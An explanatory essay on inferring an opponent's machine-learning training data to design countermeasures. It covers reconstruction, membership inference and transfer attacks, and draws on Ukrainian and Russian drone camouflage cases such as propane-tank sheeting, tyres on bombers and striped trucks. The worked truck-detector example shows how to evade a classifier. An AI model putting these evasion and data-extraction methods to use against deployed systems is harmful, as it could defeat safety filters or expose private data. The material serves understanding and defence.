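# Recreating an adversary's training data to design countermeasures

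## What training data reveals about a model

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from hand-written rules. To build one that tells trucks from tractors, engineers collect pictures of both and run a procedure that adjusts the program until it identifies them correctly. The pictures are its *training set*. Someone who knows what the training set contained can often predict which inputs the finished model will handle well and which it will get wrong. A copy of the training set, or even a fair guess at its contents, can therefore help an army hide its vehicles from a drone's recognition software or a spammer get past a mail filter.

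The *owner* trains and uses the model, and the *opponent* studies it in order to counter it. Neither term implies that a side is in the right, since a spammer and a soldier under an enemy drone are both opponents. An essay in The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, argues that a country unable to match American or Chinese spending on military AI should concentrate on the opponent's role, breaking other countries' systems partly by exploiting their dependence on data.

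### How a recognition model learns

Most recognition models learn from examples that people have labelled. Each example pairs an input, such as an aerial photograph, with the right answer, such as "truck". A category that the model has to find is a *target class*. The model contains numbers called *weights*, often many millions of them, which determine its output for any input. The weights start out more or less arbitrary. The training procedure feeds in an example, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for the whole training set, usually several times. After that, the weights stay fixed and the owner runs the model on new, unlabelled pictures.

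A *feature* is a property of the input that affects the model's output, such as a colour or an outline. Engineers chose the features by hand in older systems, but the neural networks common in image recognition learn them during training. Early layers respond to edges, as The Forge describes, and deeper layers combine the edges into complex objects, such as vehicles in satellite imagery.

This procedure can teach a model to use any property that separates the classes in the training set, whether or not a person would use it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes models that recognised cows on grass but failed on cows in other places, such as a beach. Most cows in the training set stood on grass, so the models had learned to rely on it. The paper also describes a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did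 surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from signs such as a metal token visible in the image, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes image classifiers that relied on a photographer's tag embedded in the picture. Collecting more data does not reliably fix this, because very large datasets contain such shortcuts too.

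A cow on a beach is *out of distribution* for these models, meaning that it is unlike the examples in the training set, so their output is less reliable. The owner may well not notice, because the usual test uses pictures from the same collection as the training set, which also show cows on grass. An opponent who learns that all the cows in the training set stood on grass knows, even without access to the model, that moving a cow off the grass can make the output less reliable.

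### Three kinds of reconstruction

*Reconstruction* means working back to the training examples from a model, or from facts about it. The result can be more or less complete.

*Exact reconstruction* recovers the training examples themselves. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as recovering a model's training dataset with limited access to the model and whatever extra knowledge the attacker has. It compares ten methods for image models, and the requirements are demanding. Only one can attack a fixed training set using just the model's outputs, and it needs other data that resemble the original. Another is proven to recover all the training data, but only for a particular kind of network trained in a particular way on two classes.

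*Approximate reconstruction* finds a substitute dataset with a similar effect. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) selected public texts whose influence on a model's weights matched the change made by the owner's training. A news classifier trained on the substitute texts reached 80% accuracy, compared with 88% for one trained on the real data and 65% for one trained on random texts. The substitute texts were Wikipedia passages and the real data was news articles, so the two sets need not share any documents. An opponent may be content with this, because they want the owner's files only as a way to predict how the model behaves.

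*Compositional reconstruction* estimates the share of the training set that came from each source or category. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) did this by comparing a language model's weights before and after its last round of training. For BERT, the estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per category, compared with 15.4 for a guess of equal shares. For GPT-2, the error was 10.4 points.

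*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mix of a model's training data without using the model's weights. The method has the model generate text, sorts the text into categories with a separate classifier, and then corrects for the classifier's known tendency to confuse certain categories. With six broad categories, the estimate overlapped the documented mix by about 94% or more for three models and by 79% for a fourth. With 17 categories, the overlap fell to between 62% and 66%, and for a model trained on 87 programming languages it was 30%. Outputs therefore reveal the broad make-up of a training set much more readily than the detail. The investigator also has to supply the list of categories, so the method cannot find a source that nobody thought of. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a way to infer a mix from the tokenizer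 alone (the part of a language model that cuts text into pieces), though strictly this is the mix that trained the tokenizer.

Several other attacks are easy to confuse with reconstruction. One is *model extraction*, which copies the model's behaviour rather than its training data. The attacker sends queries, collects the answers and builds a second model that answers in much the same way. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who has the model's weights can mount stronger ones.

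*Membership inference* tests whether a particular example was in the training set. A common method measures the model's error on the example and answers "yes" if the error is unusually low, since training reduces error on the examples it uses. Wen and colleagues describe membership inference as a decision and reconstruction as a search, which is harder because an attacker can check a picture they already hold but can't feasibly try every possible picture. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that a good enough membership test yields reconstruction in a setting where the attacker designs the source of the data. However, the tolerable rate of false alarms shrinks with the square of the number of training examples.

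Adding up membership tests also doesn't give a reliable estimate of the training data mix. Luo and colleagues tried eleven such methods, and none exceeded 48% overlap on the six-category task. The approach worked better for Huang and colleagues on BERT, with an error of 6.3 points, but on GPT-2 it did little better than assuming equal shares.

*Model inversion* derives a typical input for a class. In the original version, the attacker uses the model's weights to alter an image step by step, raising the model's score for a class such as one person's face. NIST points out that the result resembles the training images but is not one of them. A typical truck image obtained this way might help someone plan camouflage, but it would not show how many of the trucks in the owner's training data were white.

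### Four kinds of access

What an opponent can recover depends on the access they have. In the security literature, "white-box" access means full knowledge of the model, "black-box" access means little more than the ability to query it, and "gray-box" access covers various cases in between. For a conflict, it is more useful to ask where the information comes from.

*Captured hardware* is a device with the model on board, such as a drone recovered intact. At best it yields the weights and some of the owner's data, but it may yield much less. Bastian (2022), in *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a briefing from the US Army Cyber Institute, classifies the capture of a hardened device as black-box access, which means the opponent can feed it inputs and watch the outputs but cannot read the weights.

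*Published weights* are weights the owner has released for anyone to download, usually without the training set. The opponent can test these weights in private, as many times as they like.

An opponent with access to a working system's outputs sends it inputs and records the answers, typically through an online service. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that defeats a classifier. The owner can limit queries or watch for suspicious ones, but NIST warns that determined attackers get around such measures.

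In *inference from public facts*, the opponent reasons from what the owner could have photographed, which datasets anyone can download, and how the owner's forces tend to operate. This involves no contact with the model, and Bastian calls it the "hidden box".

Even when the owner's model is hidden, the opponent can build a *stand-in model*, which is trained on recreated or substitute data to predict how the owner's model behaves. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) describes the procedure for a spam filter. The attacker collects legitimate mail and spam from another source and, ideally, gets the real filter to label it. The attacker then trains a classifier on this mail and designs messages that defeat the classifier, hoping they will also defeat the real filter.

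Bastian reports a test of the idea on face recognition, with one network as the deployed system and another, of a different design, as the stand-in. The two were trained on separate parts of the same collection of faces. Attacks designed on the stand-in substantially degraded the deployed system's performance across 100,000 pairs of images. Using the same collection for both networks somewhat favors the attacker. Real attackers usually have far less data than the owner of a commercial service, as *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) notes, and often add altered copies of their images to compensate. One explanation in NIST's review for why attacks transfer is that different models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between the classes.

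### From access to countermeasure

Attempts to exploit training data follow much the same steps in war, commerce and the laboratory. The opponent gains some form of access and recovers or guesses the training data. They rank the features by how strongly each one affects the output, and use the ranking to predict where the model will fail. Then they build a *countermeasure*, which is a change to the model's input, or to the object it is meant to detect, that makes the model fail. The owner eventually notices and retrains the model. Some opponents skip steps. An opponent who has the model's weights can test features directly. Others have only a hunch and may start by building the countermeasure, for example by painting the object.

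The countermeasure can be crude and require no mathematics. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake web pages that steal passwords. Among 4,600 cases the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 deliberate evasions, mostly made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

How long a countermeasure lasts depends on the *retraining time*, which is how long the model's owner needs to notice it, collect examples of it and deploy an updated model. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes this cycle in spam filtering. Filters that learned from word frequencies worked well at first. Spammers then padded their messages with innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, the filters' owners adapted, and the spammers moved on to new tricks. Each use of a trick gives the owner examples of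 it. The opponent therefore has to consider *information allocation*, or what to use, reveal, share or hold back when each choice also teaches the other side. The owner has to make the same decisions about the model and its data.

### A truck detector

An invented example shows how to derive a model's weak points from its training set. Suppose a drone's truck detector uses only three features: green paint, a painted "Z" like the one on Russian vehicles in Ukraine, and a box shape. The detector is a *naive Bayes* classifier, the type that Dalvi and colleagues studied, which learns by counting. For each feature, it divides the feature's frequency on trucks by its frequency on other objects to get the *likelihood ratio*.

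| Feature | On trucks | On other objects | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green paint | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| "Z" mark | 60% | 2% | 30 | 0.41 |
| Box shape | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.14 |

The last column is calculated from the same counts. If 90% of trucks are green, then 10% are not. Among other objects, 90% are not green, so the ratio for the absence of green is 10 to 90, or 0.11.

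Suppose further that one object in ten is a truck. Before the detector takes any feature into account, the odds of a truck are 1 to 9. The detector multiplies these odds by the ratio for each feature. For a green, box-shaped truck with a Z the result is

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 9 \times 30 \times 3 = 90$$

or odds of 90 to 1, a probability of about 99%. Now the crew paints the truck white and covers the Z. The shape stays as it was:

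$$\frac{1}{9} \times 0.11 \times 0.41 \times 3 \approx 0.015$$

The score drops to about 1.5%. The truck is as much a truck as before, and a person would still recognise it.

Changing only the paint or only the Z would not hide the truck from a detector that reports anything above 50%. A white truck with a Z still scores 53%, and a green truck without one scores 55%. The green paint matters slightly more here than the Z, even though the Z has by far the higher ratio. As the last column shows, a lack of green counts heavily against "truck" because nearly all the trucks in the training set were green, whereas 40% of them had no Z. Someone building a decoy would look at the other column, because they need to add features. A green shed with a Z scores 99%, the same as the truck.

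In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the opponent also considers how burdensome the changes would be. It looks for the least burdensome set that brings the score below the threshold, and makes no change if even that burden outweighs the benefit of evasion. Paint is cheap, but a truck that is no longer box-shaped may not be very useful.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the opponent knows the classifier completely. Suppose instead that the opponent has never seen the owner's training set, but collects photographs from the press and from their own vehicle parks and counts the features in them. The resulting ratios are 4 for green paint, 10 for the Z and 1.8 for the box shape. All three are well below the true values of 9, 30 and 3, but the order is the same, with the Z highest, then the paint, then the shape. The opponent correctly concludes that they should deal with the paintwork before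 the shape.

The rough data are less helpful for deciding how much to change. Suppose the opponent counted green paint on 80% of trucks and 20% of other objects, a Z on 50% and 5%, and a box shape on 90% and 50%, which gives the ratios above. With the Z covered, a stand-in model built on these counts gives a 30% probability of a truck, which suggests that covering the Z is enough. However, the owner's detector still gives 55% and reports the truck. With both changes, the stand-in gives 2.6% and the owner's detector 1.5%, so the difference no longer matters. An opponent with poor data is better off trusting the ranking and changing more than the stand-in suggests is necessary.

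### Where the example is too simple

Naive Bayes is named for its assumption that features are independent within each class, which is seldom true of real features. If only green trucks carried a Z in the owner's photographs, then 10% of the trucks had neither feature, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities gives 4%, and the correct score for the repainted truck is 3.6%, not 1.5%. This error is small, but it grows when features overlap heavily, as "green", "olive" and "camouflage pattern" would, because the classifier then counts the same evidence several times. More strangely, the detector gives the white truck with a Z a score of 53%, although the training set contained no such vehicle.

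The same data can yield different models, which is a harder problem for the opponent. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. The network learned the position rule. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, could not have learned that rule because of how it is built. An opponent who had a perfect copy of the pictures but didn't know which type of network the owner had chosen could not have told which rule to attack.

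Likelihood ratios may also mislead because, as *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports, image models can rely on easily extracted features more than their predictive value warrants. A neural network trained on the truck photographs might rely on the green paint, which covers most of the vehicle, and give little weight to a small Z with a likelihood ratio of 30. One precaution is to train several stand-in models, as some attacks in NIST's review do, and to prefer a countermeasure that works on all of them.

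## Reading the target list of a captured drone: Zaporizhzhia, 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian attack drone flying towards a fuel station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front, failed to get around an apartment building. It hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced Russian fixed-wing model. Ukrainian air defence commanders and forensic investigators told The New York Times that it had no human pilot. Its operators had chosen the fuel station, and software on board was meant to choose the exact target, most likely the station's propane tanks. The newspaper published its investigation on 24 August, and DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) summarises it.

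Russia is the owner in this case because it trained the recognition model, and Ukraine is the opponent. An opponent usually has to work out the target classes from how the model behaves, but the Ukrainian investigators could read them directly because the Russians had not encrypted the computer that carried the model.

### What the drones carried

The computer was a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells for robots and other machines that process camera images themselves. Variants start at $249, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered modules were Jetson Orins. It said that they are not available in Russia, but that many resellers offer used ones and it cannot track them. The module lets a drone run a recognition model in flight without any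 link to the ground.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the Molniyas had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that the group of about six that flew on 6 July emitted no radio signals. Jamming the control link is useless against a drone that has none, and detectors that rely on control signals miss it. The missing antenna does not prove that the drone chose its own target. As DroneXL points out, an old-fashioned autopilot can also fly to stored coordinates in radio silence, though it would not need a Jetson. The Jetson is also weak evidence without its software, since the same module can be used for navigation alone.

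The files were better evidence. According to Ukrainian officials, they included terrain images, and code that specified which kinds of object the model had been trained to recognise and attack. The published summaries give propane tanks as the example and do not print the whole list. The terrain images were for navigating by comparison with the view from the drone's camera. They are not training examples for the target model and do not show how it recognises a propane tank.

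None of these accounts mentions investigators recovering the training images, and there is no reason to expect them on a drone, because a trained model needs only its weights to run. The accounts don't mention the weights either, though they must have been on the module in some form for the drone to recognise anything. If Ukraine has the weights in usable form, its engineers could show the model pictures of disguised tanks and see what it detects, or try to reconstruct the training data from the weights, as researchers have done with language models.

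The one published clue about the training set comes from Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who described the drone as a preprogrammed tool that its makers had trained in simulation to hunt specific objects. If he is right, at least some of the training examples were computer-generated scenes, and photographs of real Ukrainian fuel stations would be only a rough substitute for them.

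Accounts differ on whether investigators examined the module from the drone that killed the three people. Meduza reports that officials said the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, and Tom's Hardware refers to modules recovered from the attack as well as from intact test drones. According to The Insider, the Jetsons came from the wreckage of other Russian drones. Officials showed the newspaper's reporters two wrecked drones with modules inside, but Meduza notes that the wreck of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. These accounts may be compatible, because several drones flew that day and some of the AI-equipped ones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. A module "from the attack" could have come from one of those instead of the drone that hit the wall.

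This hardly matters to a defender if all the drones ran the same software, but it matters more for the historical claim. Kateryna Bondar, of the Washington think tank CSIS, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Her description of the fatal flight may rest partly on what investigators found in similar drones. The drones may not even have had identical computers, so a target list from one may not apply to another. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* reports that a Molniya recovered at the start of July had a FlyCore FC-202 board as its onboard computer.

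### What a list of classes is worth

With the list, defenders know what the drone will look for once it arrives. The owner of a fuel station can protect the propane tank first, then the shop. The list may also include types of target that no drone has yet attacked, which defenders could not learn about from past strikes. The list would be useful in Zaporizhzhia, where air defence officials said the autonomous tests had concentrated on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, and that they did not know why Russia had picked those targets.

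Objects not on the list are at less risk from this software, but they are not safe. A model trained to find propane tanks may mistake a water tank for one, and Russia has many drones that fly to coordinates or have a human pilot.

The list includes propane tanks but does not show which features the model uses to recognise them. In the invented truck detector, this would be like knowing that it looks for trucks without knowing any of its likelihood ratios. The model might rely on the tank's rounded outline, its colour, or the pumps and canopy nearby. If almost every tank in the training set stood beside a canopy, the model could have learned to use the canopy, much as the cow classifiers used grass, and covering the tank would then be less effective than its owner hoped. If the model relies on the outline, a cover that breaks up the outline might work, but paint would do little.

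An expert can still make sensible guesses. In a blog post of 6 May, *Удары по АЗС в прифронтовых регионах*, the energy analyst Omelchenko observed that gas modules, the above-ground units that hold a station's liquefied gas, often stand apart and are easy to see. He wrote that camera recognition depends on visibility, lighting, contrast and an object's distinctive features, so owners could make the modules less conspicuous even though they could not hide a whole station. That would be reasonable advice against almost any camera-guided weapon, and it does not depend on knowing how this particular model works.

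### What Ukraine knew before the code

Omelchenko wrote two months before the fatal strike, when Ukraine had been studying a related Russian drone, the V2U, for about a year. The V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that flies around looking for a target and then dives on it. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence agency published details of its components in June 2025 and described autonomous target search and selection as its key feature (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The V2U also had a Jetson Orin and apparently navigated by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*.

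That examination produced no published target list. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (2025) concluded that the value of the autonomous targeting was hard to assess because it was unclear what the drones had been trained to engage. Their autonomy was also partly inferred. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judged the V2U fully autonomous based on its onboard computer, behaviour such as coordinated group attacks, and the lack of operator-control components in intercepted drones. The V2Us that the intelligence agency described, however, carried a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which would let an operator take over. This difference suggests that there were several versions.

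The first sign of similar technology on the Molniya came in February 2026, when Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, found an unfamiliar computer between the camera and the modem of a captured drone. Lenta.ru's *В Минобороны Украины описали новую разработку России словами «противник прогрессирует»* (2026) reported that it was a module for recognising targets, but that he did not yet know what it did on this drone. Russia began testing AI-guided Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia in May. On 3 July Beskrestnov reported one that had only a camera and a computer, with no control antenna.

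Meanwhile, the strikes were showing what Russia was targeting. In May Serhii Kuiun, the director of the fuel consultancy A-95, said that Russia was hitting liquefied-gas units at fuel stations, and cited information that the drones carried stored images of such objects. Interfax-Ukraine's *Удари РФ по АЗК цілеспрямовані і потребують додаткових заходів безпеки* quotes him and includes Beskrestnov's advice to put up nets and protect the gas containers. Kuiun had the right target class but may have been slightly wrong about the mechanism, since the only stored images in later accounts are of terrain. In June the fuel businessman Dmytro Leushkin told UNIAN that drones with machine vision were attacking gas modules, and he called on the state to help disguise and shield the modules.

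Ukraine therefore already had some idea of what to protect before the forensic work, which helped to settle what the drones were aiming at. That was less obvious in June than it seems now. Oleksandr Kovalenko, spokesman for the Zaporizhzhia regional administration, said then that strikes were often directed at the whole area of a station rather than at particular parts, according to Новини.LIVE's *У Запоріжжі розробили проєкт захисту АЗС від атак РФ*. A burnt-out station does not show whether the drone was looking for the tank or just following coordinates. Code listing target classes is much stronger evidence, at least for the drones that carried it.

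The summaries of the investigation do not include the date when the code was read. Ukraine had recovered similar wreckage before 6 July, so some officials may have known more in June than they said in public. The fuel experts, though, needed only the pattern of strikes and some knowledge of what V2Us could do to give their advice.

### Nets, sand and plastic sheeting

Most protection around fuel stations is physical and works whether or not the drone recognises anything. Dotsiak (2026), in *Заправився і поїхав. Чого Києву можна повчитися в Харкова*, describes a station in Kharkiv where nets hang over the site and between metal posts. Thick ropes hang almost to the ground around the pumps to entangle small drones. Most of the petrol is underground, but the gas module stands on the surface, so the operator surrounded it with containers of sand and built a netted metal frame around them. A small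 drone should explode on the net, and the sand should stop the fragments.

A black cover on top of the module is meant to make the module harder for AI-guided drones to recognise. Zaporizhzhia similarly has plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off image recognition, along with about 390 kilometres of netting, according to Tom's Hardware. Of these measures, only the cover and the sheeting act on the model's input. They are also much cheaper than removing a tank, which is the surest way to keep a drone from finding it. Some owners have done that, as Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026) reports, and others have encased their tanks in concrete. Kuiun said in May that one chain, WOG, was moving equipment underground.

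There is some evidence that the physical barriers work. Цензор.НЕТ's *Після удару по АЗС у Запоріжжі почали захищати заправки від російських дронів* reports that in June Ivan Fedorov, the governor of Zaporizhzhia region, said existing structures had prevented deaths and injuries among staff when a drone hit a filling station. In Kharkiv, nets have stopped small piloted drones, but 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово охотиться за АЗС Харьковщины* reports cases in which the Russians sent several in a row, burned through the net and flew the next one through.

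Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the sheeting affects recognition. The most direct test would be to run the captured model on pictures of the same tanks with and without sheeting. Ukraine may have done this privately. Outsiders would need records of which type of drone attacked which station, how the tank was covered at the time, and where the drone hit. Even then, they would struggle to separate the effect of the sheeting from that of the nets around it. A Molniya missing a tank is not good evidence either, since the one on 6 July missed because a building was in the way.

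Public counts of strikes cannot show whether the sheeting fools AI-guided Molniyas. The counts include many kinds of weapon, so the total could rise even if the sheeting fooled every one of these drones. The Kyiv Independent, citing the Center for Information Resilience, a nonprofit that investigates war crimes, reports that recorded attacks on Ukrainian fuel stations rose from 15 in May to 66 in June. *Now Russia and Ukraine are fighting it out on the gas station* (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor counted 54 strikes on stations there in the 24 days to 27 July. RFE/RL's *Russia Targets Ukrainian Gas Stations With Drone Strikes* (2026) attributes more than 150 destroyed stations to the Geran-2, a much larger drone than the Molniya.

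### How Russia could respond

Encrypting the files on a module would make them unreadable to investigators who captured it without the key. But a drone with no radio link cannot receive the key from its operator in flight, so it has to carry everything it needs to unlock its own model. Encryption therefore makes reading the module slower and more expensive, perhaps prohibitively so, but not impossible in principle. If the captured computer still worked, investigators might also have black-box access to the model, as in Bastian's case of a hardened device.

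Encryption would not hide the targets for long. Once drones had repeatedly hit gas modules, Kuiun and others could name that target class without examining a drone's computer. Encryption would do more to protect what strikes do not reveal, such as the model's weights and any target classes Russia was saving for later.

Erasing the module would leave investigators with even less, but it might not work. The drones they recover in good condition are the ones in which something went wrong, so an erasure routine would have to run on a machine that had just crashed and might have lost power. Erasing the module earlier could disable the drone before it found its target.

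Russia could also change the classes, which would make an old list misleading. If defenders have covered their propane tanks, the next drones might target pumps or parked tankers. New classes require new examples, but if Kushnikov is right about the simulation, Russia may be able to generate these without photographing anything. Once the Russians know what the plastic sheeting in front of tanks looks like, they could also simulate that and add it to the training set, and the disguise may stop working.

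The Russians have to notice a disguise before they can adapt to it. Unlike a spam filter, a Molniya without a transmitter gives its owner no examples of what fooled it, and the Ukrainians end up with the wreck. Beskrestnov has repeatedly said that Russia uses V2U flights to train its neural network. As Calibre Defence noted, this would only work if the Russians recovered the drones or received data from them, which the V2U's modem might have allowed. For the Molniyas, they would need another source, such as a second drone watching the attack or photographs in the Ukrainian press.

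No published account shows that Russia has encrypted the modules, added an erasure routine or changed the classes in response to the captures. The nearest evidence is a remark by Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, that the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so they can fix them.

Ukrainian officials withheld some details and disclosed others. After the find of 3 July, Beskrestnov said that the military would look for countermeasures quietly and asked people to hand in or report any drone parts, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya", utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Kovalenko had already declined to give details of the region's design for protecting stations. Yet in August officials let a newspaper report that the modules were unencrypted and that investigators had read the target code. This drew attention to the civilian deaths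 and to the American chips in Russian weapons, but it also gave Russia a reason to start encrypting the modules. The disclosure probably did little harm, because the Russians already knew that the modules were unencrypted and that some of the drones had not exploded. The sheeting was never much of a secret, since any passing driver could see it.

Russia can use the same methods on Ukrainian drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. If any of those drones came down intact, Russian investigators could read their onboard computers unless Ukraine had encrypted them.

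## Tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks: guessing what a model was trained on

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with bold white stripes began to circulate on Telegram and X. Ukraine, whose drones carry the recognition models, is the owner in this case, and Russia is the opponent. The painters could make a fair guess at the training set without capturing a drone, because Ukraine could only have photographed trucks that Russia actually drove, and the standard ones were dark green, some with a painted Z. Russia may have made a similar guess when it put tyres on its bombers three years earlier.

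### Tyres on the wings

A satellite photograph of 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber with tyres laid across its wings and the top of its fuselage at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft, including Su-34 combat jets. Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked the base many times by then. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) adds that Ukraine had also begun using a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, reportedly with an infrared imaging seeker, and had received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which use infrared images to find their targets at the end of the flight.

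Some observers thought the tyres were a physical shield against drones. The War Zone, a defence news site, argued in 2023 that Russia more likely wanted to confuse missile seekers. In September 2024 it quoted Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. Moore called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" of a change that makes a plane hard for many computer vision models to identify. The site presented this in its headline as confirmation of Russia's purpose. But in the quoted remarks, Moore described the effect on the models and did not discuss what Russian commanders intended. Their motive is still an inference, and they may have used the tyres for both reasons.

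In a later attack on the bombers, on 1 June 2025, Ukrainian first-person-view drones destroyed or damaged as many as 41 aircraft at several Russian bases, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. The attack is little evidence of whether the tyres work, because these drones send video to a pilot, and a person can recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

### Matching a picture and recognising a class

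The War Zone and Moore were talking about different technologies. An image-matching seeker carries stored pictures of its target. In the simplest version, the software slides a stored picture across the camera's view, scores the similarity at each position, and steers towards the best match if the score is high enough. The software doesn't need training on examples. Tyres lower the score because they put dark discs where the stored picture shows a smooth wing, and in infrared they may also change the pattern of warm and cool areas.

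A trained model learns from many examples instead of comparing the view with a single picture, so it can often recognise a bomber from an angle that none of the examples showed. Tyres affect it only if they disturb the features it relies on. If it relies on the outline of the wings, a row of tyres along the middle may make little difference.

Against a seeker that matches images, the opponent only has to guess what the stored picture looks like. For a parked bomber, it is probably a view from above with clean wings. However, the seeker's owner can respond by storing a new picture, and one good satellite photograph of a bomber with tyres on might be enough. Guessing is harder against a trained model, because the same pictures can produce models that rely on different features. If the opponent guesses right, though, the owner needs many labelled examples and another round of training, which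 takes longer than storing a new picture.

Moore was concerned with this slower remedy. She wanted users in the field to be able to label new pictures themselves and have a model retrained on them. If an army takes six months to teach its model about tyres, she said, the adversary can undo that work the next day by putting something else on the wings.

Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, and at least one submarine silhouette, with a fake sail, has appeared at a naval base. These are decoys, like the green shed with a Z in the invented truck example.

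### Stripes on the trucks

*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Ural and KAMAZ trucks painted in two patterns, one of broad, mostly straight bands like a zebra's and the other of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both patterns cover most of the outside of the truck, including the wheels. "Dazzle" was the British name for a First World War paint scheme for warships, whose contrasting shapes made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's course and speed. The paint on the trucks is instead meant to keep software from recognising them as trucks.

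The main threat to the trucks was the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine had been using since the spring. RFE/RL reported in early June that Ukraine's drones were hitting Russian logistics up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Software on the Hornet may flag possible targets, an operator selects one, and the drone completes the attack by itself. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, citing The Telegraph, reports that the drones were trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment.

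Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the features such a model learns include colours, patterns, textures and gradients. Paint can change all of these. RFE/RL suggested that forest green and the Z would be obvious cues for a model trained on this war. White stripes break up the green, can hide a Z, and add strong edges that do not follow the shape of the truck. Like the painters, De Cubber was reasoning from what the training images must have shown.

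Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, said that dazzle paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution". The plastic sheeting around propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia relies on the same principle, though it may not work. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, published in July 2026 by Humphreys's group, the Radionavigation Laboratory, says that models often rely on very specific features, a weakness it calls "brittleness". But a model that relied on the cab, the wheels and the cargo box might still find a striped truck easily. De Cubber was sure that patterns missing from the training data would affect the detector, but he did not estimate by how much.

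De Cubber pointed out that a weapon's target classes have to stay narrow, which is a reason for the owner not to solve the problem by training a model to recognise trucks of any colour. An army that trains a model on military buses does not want it to generalise to school buses. Russian army trucks share the roads of occupied Ukraine with civilian vehicles, so the features that make a model miss a striped truck may also stop it from attacking a grocery lorry.

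The invented truck detector shows how steep this trade-off can be. The truck with white paint and a covered Z scored 1.5%. The owner could catch it by lowering the reporting threshold from 50% to 1.5%, but on the same counts, the detector would then report 38% of other objects as trucks, up from under 4%. These would include every box-shaped object that is neither green nor marked with a Z, because such objects get exactly the same score as the repainted truck.

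### What the paint leaves exposed

Branka Marijan of the Canadian research institute Project Ploughshares said that stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on a thermal camera, which detects the warmth of the truck's engine and body. Nick Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI said that the result would also depend on whether the paint itself reduced the heat signature. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a reprint from France 24, quotes both.

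The stripes also make a truck much easier for a person to see, and Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that develops military technology, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every drone strike. The paint may still help if one operator oversees several drones and looks mainly at what the software flags, because the operator may never notice a truck that the software misses. As Newdick observes, the paint is presumably meant to hinder the search for targets more than the final approach, and it makes most sense where few Ukrainians are watching.

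Ukraine could also train a model to look for the stripes. Almost nothing else on the road looks like a zebra-striped KAMAZ, so the paint would mark the truck as Russian. Marijan warned that if this were done too aggressively, the model might start to flag logos on civilian vehicles or designs on buildings.

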